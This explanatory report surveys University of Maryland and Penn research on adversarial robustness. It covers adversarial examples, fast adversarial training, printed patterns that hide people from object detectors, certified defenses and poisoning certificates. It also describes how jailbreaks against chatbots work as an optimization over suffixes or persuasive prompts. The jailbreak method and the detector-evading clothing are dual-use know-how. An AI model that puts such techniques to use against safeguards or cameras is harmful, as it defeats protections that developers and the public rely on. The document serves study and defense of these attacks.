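# University of Maryland and University of Pennsylvania research on watermarking, certified defenses and jailbreak defense

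## Who are the two groups, and what problem do they share?

Adversarial robustness is the part of machine learning that deals with inputs altered on purpose to make a model fail. Researchers first studied it mostly in image classifiers, which label pictures. Since 2023 much of the work has moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because users keep finding ways to make them produce text that their developers tried to block. Research groups at the University of Maryland, College Park, and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) made that move. Their work, often done with partners elsewhere, includes a well-known watermark for AI-written text, proofs about the limits of AI-text detectors, defenses with mathematical guarantees, a defense against attacks on chatbots, and a shared benchmark for such attacks.

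### The researchers

Tom Goldstein is the Volpi-Cupal Endowed Professor of Computer Science at Maryland and directs the university's Center for Machine Learning. He came to the subject from optimization, the mathematics of finding the best values for many variables at once. His profile from the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS), *Thomas Goldstein*, still lists MRI and CT scanning among the applications of his work. As an associate professor, he led a project on protecting machine learning systems from deception attacks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it with $3.1 million, according to Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures*.

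His colleague Soheil Feizi, an associate professor, works on provable defenses and on the limits of detecting AI-made text and images. In *Reliable & Trustworthy AI*, Feizi also lists machine unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) and the reliability of AI agents. He founded the startup RELAI.ai in 2024 and testified that year before a US House task force on AI. Furong Huang, also an associate professor, combines trustworthy machine learning with sequential decision-making, where each action changes later choices. University of Maryland's *Furong Huang* emphasizes her work on large general-purpose models for robots. The three run separate research programs but also publish together. They and 16 other researchers co-wrote a 2025 report on a competition to stress-test image watermarks.

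The Penn group comes from engineering. George Pappas, the UPS Foundation Professor of Transportation and an associate dean for research, studies control systems, robotics and formal methods, which use proofs to check that a system meets its specification. Hamed Hassani is an associate professor of electrical and systems engineering who also has appointments in computer science and statistics, and his Penn Engineering page lists a visiting post at Google Research. Many of his earlier papers concern error-correcting codes and optimization. Feizi co-wrote one from 2018, so he and Hassani had worked together before either group began studying chatbots.

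Pappas and Hassani co-supervised Alexander Robey, who finished his doctorate in 2024 with the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. He is first or joint first author of two of the Penn group's main papers on language models: SmoothLLM, a defense that makes random changes to copies of a prompt, and JailbreakBench, the shared benchmark. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University under J. Zico Kolter. His curriculum vitae lists the post as ending in May 2026, but Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), published in April, describes him as a former fellow there.

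Kolter had earlier supervised Eric Wong's doctorate. Wong joined Penn in 2022 and is an assistant professor of computer and information science. His CV credits him with the first provable defenses against adversarial examples. Edgar Dobriban, an associate professor at Penn's Wharton School, is the group's statistician. His faculty page lists AI safety and robustness alongside uncertainty quantification, the study of how far one can trust a model's stated confidence.

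In *Robustness in the age of LLMs*, a lecture he gave at Penn in February 2024, Robey showed the field's history on a time axis marked 2012, 2019 and 2023. Adversarial robustness comes first, then distribution shift, where data differ from the training data for ordinary reasons such as new weather or a new camera. AI safety, which includes attacks on chatbots, comes last. A second label on the same picture runs from "more synthetic" to "more realistic". That is a fair description of how the threats changed, because few criminals have a reason to alter an image by invisible amounts, but anyone with an internet connection can type a prompt.

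### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. It uses those numbers to compute a score for every possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a photograph that a classifier had labeled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and changed its pixel values by amounts too small for a viewer to notice. The classifier labeled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The new picture is an *adversarial example*, an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong.

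Random noise of the same size would almost certainly not have changed the label. To see why, suppose a toy classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors, or 150,528 numbers. Its score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of those numbers, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may move each number up or down by 0.007. If the attacker matches every shift to the sign of its weight, all the shifts raise the score, and the total gain is 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the signs are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The matched shifts have nearly 400 times the effect of the random ones, though both changes look equally faint to a person.

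Modern networks are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but for very small changes to the image, many behave enough like one for the same reasoning to work. An attacker who can compute how the score responds to each pixel knows whether to raise or lower it.

### The worst case as a formula

Ordinary training looks for a model that does well on average. Robust training asks it to do well on average even after an attacker has picked the worst allowed change to each input:

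min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct answer, and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, chosen from the set Δ of allowed perturbations. The model's output is f, and the loss ℓ grows as that output gets further from y. E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner "max"), and the developer chooses θ to minimize the average of that maximum (the outer "min"). If Δ contains only zero, the inner "max" disappears and the formula describes ordinary training.

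The formula is meaningful only once researchers specify Δ, which they do in the *threat model*, a description of what an attacker knows, may change and wants. In a white-box threat model the attacker can read the model's parameters, while in a black-box one the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The *perturbation budget* is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. For images, a common budget limits how much any single pixel value may change. Researchers have to state the budget with every result, because a classifier that withstands tiny pixel changes may still fail on a rotated picture.

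Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers bound it from two sides. A successful attack provides one harmful δ, so the true worst case is at least that bad. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a model's output on a given input. For many inputs, there is neither a known attack nor a proof. *Adversarial training*, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training, often leaves a model in this position because it tends to make attacks harder to find but doesn't prove that untried attacks would fail.

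That gap is also the most common reason defenses turn out to be weaker than their inventors believed. A defense may stop every published attack only because it disrupts the search those attacks use, while many harmful inputs remain. Researchers therefore test with an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defense. If the attack succeeds, it proves that the defense fails under that threat model, but surviving it is weaker evidence of security because the result depends on how hard and how skillfully the testers tried.

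### How a language model chooses words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, if the vocabulary had three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then either draws a token at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position.

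*Entropy* measures how uncertain the choice of token is at a given position. It is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability times the logarithm of one over that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. Eight equally likely tokens give 3 bits, and the three-token example gives about 1.2. If one token has a 99% probability and another has the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Entropy is low after "The capital of France is" and high at the opening of a short story, where many continuations are plausible. A watermark that works by nudging the choice of tokens needs positions with some entropy, because it can hardly influence the choice when one token is almost certain.

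### Jailbreaks

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. The University of Pennsylvania's *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper* describes two kinds. Some attackers add a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. Others use social engineering, persuading the model with tactics like those con artists use on people.

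In his lecture Robey wrote both as a single search. Let G be the attacker's harmful goal, P the prompt, and LLM(P) the model's response. A *judge*, written JB, is a model or rule that decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak, returning 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The attacker then looks for

max over P of Pr[ JB( LLM(P), G ) = 1 ]

The formula uses a probability because the same prompt can produce different responses on different tries. The attacker's problem has the same form as the inner half of the robustness formula, with prompts in place of perturbations and the judge in place of the loss. The resemblance is closest for suffix attacks, where the attacker leaves the request unchanged, searches only over the characters that follow it, and counts a success when the response opens with a chosen phrase. The probability of that phrase is a product of next-token probabilities,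 which the attacker can compute from the logits and increase step by step, much as an image attacker increases the score for "gibbon".

The formula doesn't specify how to build the judge. The lecture gave three options: a check for a particular string, a second language model that grades the answer, or a classifier trained for safety, such as Meta's Llama Guard. These can disagree. A string check can overstate how well an attack works, because it will count as a success a response that begins agreeably but contains nothing useful. Any reported *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, therefore depends on the judge.

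A jailbreak's success rate also depends on the target model's operating state. Evaluations have usually reported one success rate for a model in its default state. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) instead held each attack fixed and varied the state. Across seven safety-trained models and three attacks, this could raise or lower the success rate substantially. A threat model for chatbots therefore has to describe the target's setup in some detail, as well as what the attacker can do.

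### Scoring a detector

An AI-text detector scores each document and flags those above a threshold as AI-generated. Its *true positive rate* is the share of AI-generated texts it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags.

A low false positive rate can still lead to many false accusations. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 student essays, a detector with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag, on average, 40 of the AI essays and 9 or 10 of the 950 human ones, so nearly a fifth of the accused students would have done nothing wrong. Raising the detection threshold would reduce false accusations but miss more AI text. *AUROC* summarizes this trade-off over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is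 perfect. Because AUROC includes thresholds that no teacher would use, a detector can have a high AUROC and still catch very little AI text at a false positive rate a school would accept.

The University of Maryland's *Researchers Develop and Test AI Text-Detector Tools* reports that the three Maryland researchers drew different conclusions from these errors in 2023. Feizi held that the distributions of human and AI writing are too similar for a detector to classify a sentence reliably, and he worried most about false accusations against students whose first language is not English. Huang agreed that the existing tools were poor but expected them to improve with more training data and longer passages, in what she called an arms race with evasion. Goldstein preferred to put a signal into the text as the model writes it, because human writing is very unlikely to contain that signal by chance.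 He granted that this would work in practice only if companies such as OpenAI cooperated on a standard.

### Three versions of one problem

Image robustness, text detection and jailbreak defense all fit the same worst-case formula once someone specifies what the attacker may change. Against an image classifier, the attacker changes pixel values within a budget to cause a wrong label. Against a text detector, the attacker rewrites an AI-generated passage, keeping its meaning, until the detector's score drops below the threshold; a forger can instead write text that the detector wrongly attributes to an AI model. Against a chatbot's safeguards, the attacker may send any prompt, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Guarantees are harder to prove for text and prompts than for images. A limit on pixel values can be written in one line of algebra, and a proof can cover everything within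 it. "Same meaning" has no agreed definition, and when the attacker can choose any prompt, there is no original input to measure a distance from. A certificate for text therefore has to assume a narrower kind of change, such as a limited number of altered characters, and a real attacker may not stay within that limit.

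## How did Maryland make adversarial training cheap and carry attacks into the physical world?

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into building the attacks. In 2019, a Maryland-led team removed nearly all of this extra computation. The same year, Maryland researchers and colleagues at Facebook AI printed attacks on posters and sweatshirts to test whether the attacks could hide people from a camera. Goldstein worked on both projects and on an earlier proof about whether any classifier can avoid adversarial examples.

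### Where the cost comes from

A network learns from small groups of images called minibatches. For each minibatch, the software runs the images forward through the network to find the loss, then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so each weight update takes one forward and one backward pass.

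An attacker applies the same computation to the pixels instead of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving each pixel value up or down by the full perturbation budget according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and brings the image back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Each step needs a forward and backward pass, so training against a seven-step attack (PGD-7) takes eight forward-backward passes per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the weights.

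Training a large network with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU). ImageNet has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs to train robust models on it. Single-step training took much less computation, but the resulting models usually resisted only single-step attacks.

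### Free adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, noticed that the backward pass for the weights already does nearly all the work needed for the attack. Carrying it one layer further, to the input, gives the gradient for the pixels as well. Their method works as follows:

1. Add the current perturbation to the images in a minibatch.
2. Run one forward and backward pass to get both gradients.
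3. Use the weight gradient to lower the loss and the pixel gradient to raise it, keeping the perturbation within the budget.
4. Repeat these steps on the same minibatch until it has had *m* turns, then carry the last perturbation over to the next minibatch as a starting point.

Replaying each minibatch *m* times gives each image a multi-step attack. To keep the replays from lengthening the run, the method goes through the dataset *m* times less often. Suppose an ordinary run makes 80,000 weight updates, with one pass each. PGD-7 training with the same number of updates needs 640,000 passes. Free training with *m* = 8 needs 80,000, because it draws 10,000 minibatches and uses each one eight times.

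The network still sees each image equally often, but in bursts, and accuracy on unaltered images falls when *m* is large. Each attack step is also slightly out of date, since the weights change at the same moment as the perturbation. Neither problem did much harm on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255:

| Training method | Passes per weight update | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Training time |
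|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 minutes |
| Free, *m* = 2 | 1 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 minutes |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 1 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 minutes |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |

Free training with *m* = 8 was about seven times faster than PGD-7 and equally robust. The paper claims a speedup of 7 to 30 times. The upper end comes from a comparison with an ImageNet method that trained against a 30-step attack and needed 31 times as much computation as ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues also tried 100 attack steps, which lowered the robust accuracy only to 46.2%, and they plotted the loss around test images to check that the attacks weren't failing merely because of masked gradients. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reported 46.1% robust accuracy in a separate run on a wider network.

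The team trained on ImageNet in under 50 hours, using one workstation with four P100 GPUs. When a 50-step attack could change each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255, the best model classified 43.4% of images correctly, against 0.05% for an ordinary model. Its accuracy on clean images was 64.4%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary model.

When the perturbation budget doubled to 4, free training was faster than training against a two-step attack but produced a less robust model. It reached 31.9% robust accuracy in 50 hours, compared with 36.4% in 174 hours for two-step training. Free training of a larger network almost closed the accuracy gap, but it took about 2.4 times as long as for the smaller one, which used up more than half of the time saved.

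### A faster rival, and a sudden collapse

Less than a year later, Wong (then still at Carnegie Mellon), Rice and Kolter brought back the single-step attack in *Fast is better than free* (2020). They suspected that free training worked where FGSM training had failed because it starts each attack from the previous minibatch's perturbation instead of from zero. When they tested this with FGSM on CIFAR-10, starting from zero gave 0% robust accuracy, starting from the previous perturbation gave 42.4%, and starting from a random point gave 44.0%.

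The random-start method reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free training, and matched free training on ImageNet in 12 hours instead of 50. Much of the CIFAR-10 gap came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which any method can use. When all three methods used them, the random-start method took 6.3 minutes to reach 45%, free training took 17.4 and PGD-7 took 17.5. Free training had lost its speed advantage over PGD-7, the method it was meant to replace, because it gained less from the new schedule.

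Wong and colleagues also named the main weakness of single-step training, *catastrophic overfitting*, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost nothing partway through a run. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a run in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so testing only against FGSM would have made the model seem to be improving.

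Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts only postpone the problem. On CIFAR-10, random starts raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6 to 9, but at 10 robust accuracy was again 0%. Free training also collapsed at larger budgets. The researchers traced the failure to the shape of the loss. A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays roughly constant across the allowed region. Once the gradient changes sharply near the training images, the step can land on a harmless perturbation and miss damaging ones nearby.

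In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed that a collapsed model can do well against attacks that use the exact step size used in training but badly against attacks with smaller steps, so they varied the step size during training. A method that looks stable on CIFAR-10 may still collapse on other datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, two earlier fast methods ended with robust accuracy below 2%, while theirs reached 35.5%.

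Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the weights instead. Within 100 minibatches, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving step by step from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by about 70%. Minimizing the loss therefore did little to push the weights back. Pan reset them to the running average whenever robustness on held-out images dropped, which prevented collapse in every run of a training method designed for the purpose. Resetting did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts.

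By 2026 other methods had overtaken free training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than 20 methods with the same network, the same schedule and no extra data, then tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, free training reached 44.3% accuracy under attack after 1,979 seconds of training. A smoothed version of the random-start method reached 48.6% in 1,824 seconds, and PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.5% but needed 7,027 seconds. Free training also trailed on the two harder datasets. Its results were more consistent than those of the basic random-start method, varying by about 0.2 percentage points across three CIFAR-10 runs, compared with 5.3.

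The idea of reusing gradients has outlasted the original algorithm. Teymourian and colleagues use the gradient from one weight update to set the step size for the next attack, which adds almost no computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) applied gradient reuse to another training method but found that the simplest version made training unstable.

### Hiding a person from a detector

In all of these experiments the attacker could edit the image file directly, but someone walking past a security camera can only change how they look. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) tested whether a printed pattern could hide a person from an object detector, a system that finds things in a picture and draws a labeled box around each one.

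A detector starts with thousands of candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes spread across the image. It scores each box by how likely it is to contain an object. One-stage detectors such as YOLOv2 score and label the boxes together, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick promising boxes and then classify their contents. Since many boxes usually cover the same person, the software keeps the one with the highest score and discards those that overlap it.

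A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it scores many overlapping boxes around each object. With a classifier, an attacker needs to change only one answer for the whole image. If an attack on a detector suppresses the best box, the next best replaces it. To hide a person from the detector, the pattern has to lower the scores of every box that overlaps them, often hundreds or thousands at once.

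The team optimized each pattern on 10,000 photographs containing people. Software pasted the pattern over each person, randomly varying its brightness, contrast and angle, and adjusted it to lower the detector's scores for all the boxes. The team optimized the pattern against the target detector in the white-box tests and against a different detector in the black-box tests.

In the digital tests, the researchers pasted patterns into image files and measured average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100. YOLOv2 scored 63.6 on people without a pattern, 48.0 when a plain grey patch covered part of each person, and 10.7 with the pattern optimized against it, so covering the body explained only a small part of the drop. The same pattern cut the newer YOLOv3 from 81.6 to 18.1 and a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. Patterns made for Faster R-CNN transferred less well, and YOLOv3 still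 scored between 37.5 and 57.6 against them.

For the poster tests, the team photographed people holding ten printed patterns at 15 locations, at two distances and two heights. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box for the person. The optimized patterns worked better than the controls, but less well than in the digital tests. An upside-down copy of the best pattern did poorly. Any busy texture would work equally well either way up, so this result suggests that the attack exploited something specific the detector had learned.

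To find out why printing weakened the attack, the researchers printed photographs of people, dressed these paper dolls in small paper patterns and photographed the result. The attack worked only slightly better with the dolls than with the posters, even though paper copies reproduce the digital images closely. The team concluded that most of the loss came from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing.

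Printing the patterns on clothing added folds and movement. One person wore the designs at ten locations, facing toward and away from the camera at two distances. Sweatshirts designed against the YOLOv2 detector evaded it in about 50% of photographs, but they worked poorly against other detectors. Simulating crumpled fabric during optimization made the pattern less effective, apparently because it made the optimization harder. The digital tests measured average precision rather than success rate, so the drop from digital to physical performance can't be calculated exactly. But a sweatshirt that fails in about half of photographs offers little protection from a camera that records continuously.

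### Later physical tests

Later researchers designed for folds, viewing angles and movement from the start. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also targeted YOLOv2 and reported 86.56% success in digital tests. In physical tests, it reached up to 100% when the wearer stood still and 77% when the scene was moving. Physical attacks therefore don't always do worse than digital ones, at least against a detector the attacker has studied.

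Newer detectors stop some older patterns, but people can still design new ones that work. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that an earlier attack, AdvYolo, succeeded only 0.12% of the time against YOLOv9, while the paper's new clothing texture succeeded 56.34% of the time. The new texture's success rate ranged from 40.32% against YOLOv3 to 95.60% against two other detectors. The researchers also printed textures designed against Faster R-CNN and filmed them outdoors, where they remained effective across poses, angles and distances.

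*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) found that one set of clothes could defeat several defenses in the physical world. Earlier defenses had mostly been tested against small patches, so the paper tested clothing with the pattern repeated over the whole fabric. Such studies are hard to compare when each uses different wearers, lighting and camera positions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) made its tests repeatable by displaying patches on a flat screen, but a screen doesn't reproduce the folds of real fabric.

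### Can any classifier avoid adversarial examples?

Defenses had been failing so regularly by 2018 that Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, including Feizi, asked in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) whether the problem lay with the defenses or was inherent to the task. Their argument depends on an odd fact about high-dimensional spaces. If we color half the surface of a sphere of radius 1, then add every point on the surface within 0.1 of the colored half, we cover 55% of the surface in three dimensions and at least 99.6% in 1,000 dimensions.

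A mathematical result called an isoperimetric inequality extends this to regions of any shape that cover at least half the sphere. If a classifier labels no more than half of all possible points "cat", the "not cat" region covers at least half. Nearly every point, including nearly every point labeled "cat", is then a short distance from the "not cat" region, wherever the boundary lies.

Real images fit better in a cube, with one dimension for each pixel value and every value between 0 and 1. There the authors proved that a random image from such a class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

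1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

Here ε is straight-line distance, and U is the highest density the class reaches in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%. That would be alarming for CIFAR-10, because a distance of 1 is small in its 3,072-dimensional cube, which measures about 55 from corner to opposite corner.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread, however, and the result depends heavily on U. Suppose a class evenly fills a smaller cube with sides half as long. U is then 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18, a third of the way across the full cube. A change that large might turn the picture into something else, but the paper's definition would still count it as adversarial. If the images lie on an infinitely thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite. The paper thickens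 the surface by first adding a little random noise to each pixel.

The guarantee has other limits. It assumes that the classifier labels every possible input, so a system that can answer "don't know" may escape it, although an attacker could still push images into that category. It shows that adversarial examples exist but not that anyone can find them in a reasonable time. It is also weak when attacks are limited by a cap on the change to each pixel, the most common limit in image research. At a cap of 8 out of 255, the formula gives a negative number even when U is 1, and the paper's tighter version helps only when a class occupies a very small part of the cube.

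The group also tested the common belief that images with more pixels are inherently easier to attack. They enlarged the MNIST handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height doubles the distance an attacker needs, in proportion to the images' larger scale, so resolution alone makes no fundamental difference. They then compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs of almost the same dimension. The photographs were much easier to attack, even after adversarial training. The group attributed this to the photographs' greater variety and complexity.

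*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies this kind of geometry to image networks with random weights. The Maryland paper called the original question "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures a change. In Pan and Yao's 2026 tests, even the most robust CIFAR-10 models misclassified about half of the images under attack. Nobody knows how much of that error is unavoidable, because nobody can measure U for real photographs.

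## What can Soheil Feizi's group certify, and where do the guarantees end?

From 2019 on, Feizi's group at Maryland built classifiers that come with a certificate for each input. For most of these certificates, the software runs one or more models on altered versions of the data and counts their answers, and a proof gives the maximum number an attacker could change. If that many changes could not overturn the winning answer's lead, the answer is certified.

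### From noise to a guarantee

*Randomized smoothing* means running a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and taking the majority answer. Earlier work had proved only loose guarantees for it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the exact guarantee for Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

Their method turns any existing classifier, f, into a smoothed classifier. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to each pixel value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the label that came up most often.

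Suppose there are only two labels, and f labels noisy copies of x "panda" with probability p, which is above one half. If an attacker changes the image by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ but keeps its shape. How far the probability of "panda" can then fall depends on f. The proof assumes nothing about f except p, so it has to cover the worst classifier with that p. That classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and labels everything beyond it "not panda". Only movement toward or away from the boundary can change its label, so the problem reduces to a single bell curve.

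Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The flat boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. After the shift, the probability of "panda" is Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ ), which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With more than two labels, the certified radius is

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top label and the runner-up. No proof that uses only these two probabilities can give a larger radius, because for any longer shift some classifier with the same probabilities would change its answer.

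Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability, with 99.9% confidence. Say σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 84,500 of the 100,000 copies are labeled "panda". The lower bound on p₁ is then about 84.1%, which leaves at most 15.9% for any other label. Applying Φ⁻¹ to these two numbers gives about 1 and −1, so R = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. No change with a straight-line length below 0.5 can alter the label. Such a change could move one pixel value by 127 out of 255, or a thousand values by 4 each. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the radius would be only about 1.9, because p₁ can't be proven to equal 1 from a finite sample.

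On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 correctly labeled 49% of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The best classifiers for radii of 1 and 3 did the same for 37% and 12% of images at those radii. Larger radii need more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% for the radius 0.5 classifier to 44% for the radius 3 classifier. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the image, but the classifier then gave no label for 12% of images.

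Still, this was the only certified defense that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Other methods, such as bounding a network's Lipschitz constant (how much its output can change per unit change in its input), gave very loose guarantees for large networks.

### Missing pixels and stickers

Straight-line distance is a poor measure of attacks that change only a few pixels but change them completely, because turning one gray-scale pixel from black to white covers a distance of 1. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, removed pixels at random instead of adding noise. Each copy of the image keeps k of its d pixels and replaces the rest with a "null" value that matches no real color.

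If a copy happens to contain none of the attacked pixels, it is identical before and after the attack, and so is its label. When the attacker changes ρ pixels, the share of possible copies that contain at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. The attack can lower the top label's share of the votes by at most Δ, so a share above 50% + Δ is safe. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 of them and the attacker changes 8, Δ is about 38%, and the top label needs roughly 88% of the votes.

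Keeping more pixels makes the copies easier to classify but also more likely to include an attacked pixel. On MNIST, keeping 45 pixels was the best compromise, with 96.7% accuracy and certificates for 8 or more changed pixels on at least half of the test images. Keeping 100 raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median certificate to 4. On ImageNet, the best median was 16 pixels, with 61% accuracy, compared with 76% for an ordinary network. A concurrent method filled in random colors instead of nulls, which gave the classifier no indication of which pixels were real. Its medians were 4 pixels on MNIST and 1 on ImageNet.

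Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier and had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with 22 for the best earlier defense. For a typical digit, the smallest successful attack therefore changes between 8 pixels, the median guaranteed by the proof, and 31, the median in the test.

A sticker on a road sign changes many pixels, but all in one place. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, used this by classifying one vertical band of the image at a time, with everything else removed, and counting each result as a vote. A square patch m pixels wide can touch only m + s − 1 bands of width s. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 band positions, since bands that run off one edge continue at the other. If the bands are 4 pixels wide and the patch is 5, the patch touches 8 of them. At worst, all 8 votes move from the winner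 to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 16. A lead of 17 votes is therefore safe wherever the patch goes.

The software can run all 32 copies, so the certificate involves no sampling and no chance of error, which is why the title includes the word "derandomized". By contrast, there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in a digit, too many to run.

The method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against any 5-by-5 patch, with 83.8% accuracy on clean images. The first certified patch defense, which Goldstein had co-developed, certified 30.3% with 47.8% clean accuracy, though it did better than the new method on MNIST. On ImageNet, the new method certified 13.9% of images against 42-by-42-pixel patches. NeurIPS reviewers disagreed over whether the method was more than a bag of tricks. The meta-review (2020) called the idea "not technically deep" but recommended the paper for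 the method's simplicity and strong results.

A successor called Smoothed ViT improved the certificates, needed less computation and lost little accuracy on unaltered images, according to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023). *Filtered-ViT* (2025) criticizes such guarantees for assuming a patch of known size in one place, when flaws in medical scans can be irregular and scattered. The guarantee also wouldn't apply to the sweatshirts that Wu and colleagues printed, because the pattern covered much of the wearer's body and the target was an object detector.

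### Poisoned training data

So far the attacker has changed the image that the classifier has to label. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds, removes or alters training examples, so that the finished model makes mistakes later. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave what they believed was the first certificate against poisoning of this general kind. Their method has four steps:

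1. Compute a hash of each training image, a number that depends on that image and nothing else. They used the sum of its pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to assign the image to one of k parts.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Run all k models on a new image and return the label with the most votes.

One added image lands in one part, so it can corrupt only one model. That model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by two. The certificate is therefore half the gap, rounded down. In this example with 50 models, "cat" leads "dog" by 17 votes, and the certificate is 8:

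| Label | Votes with clean data | Worst case after 8 added images | Worst case after 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 29 | 21 | 20 |
| Dog | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| Deer | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Ties go to whichever label comes first in a fixed list, which can lower a certificate by one. Altering an image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered image may be assigned to a different part.

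The median certificates varied widely between datasets:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 images |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 images |
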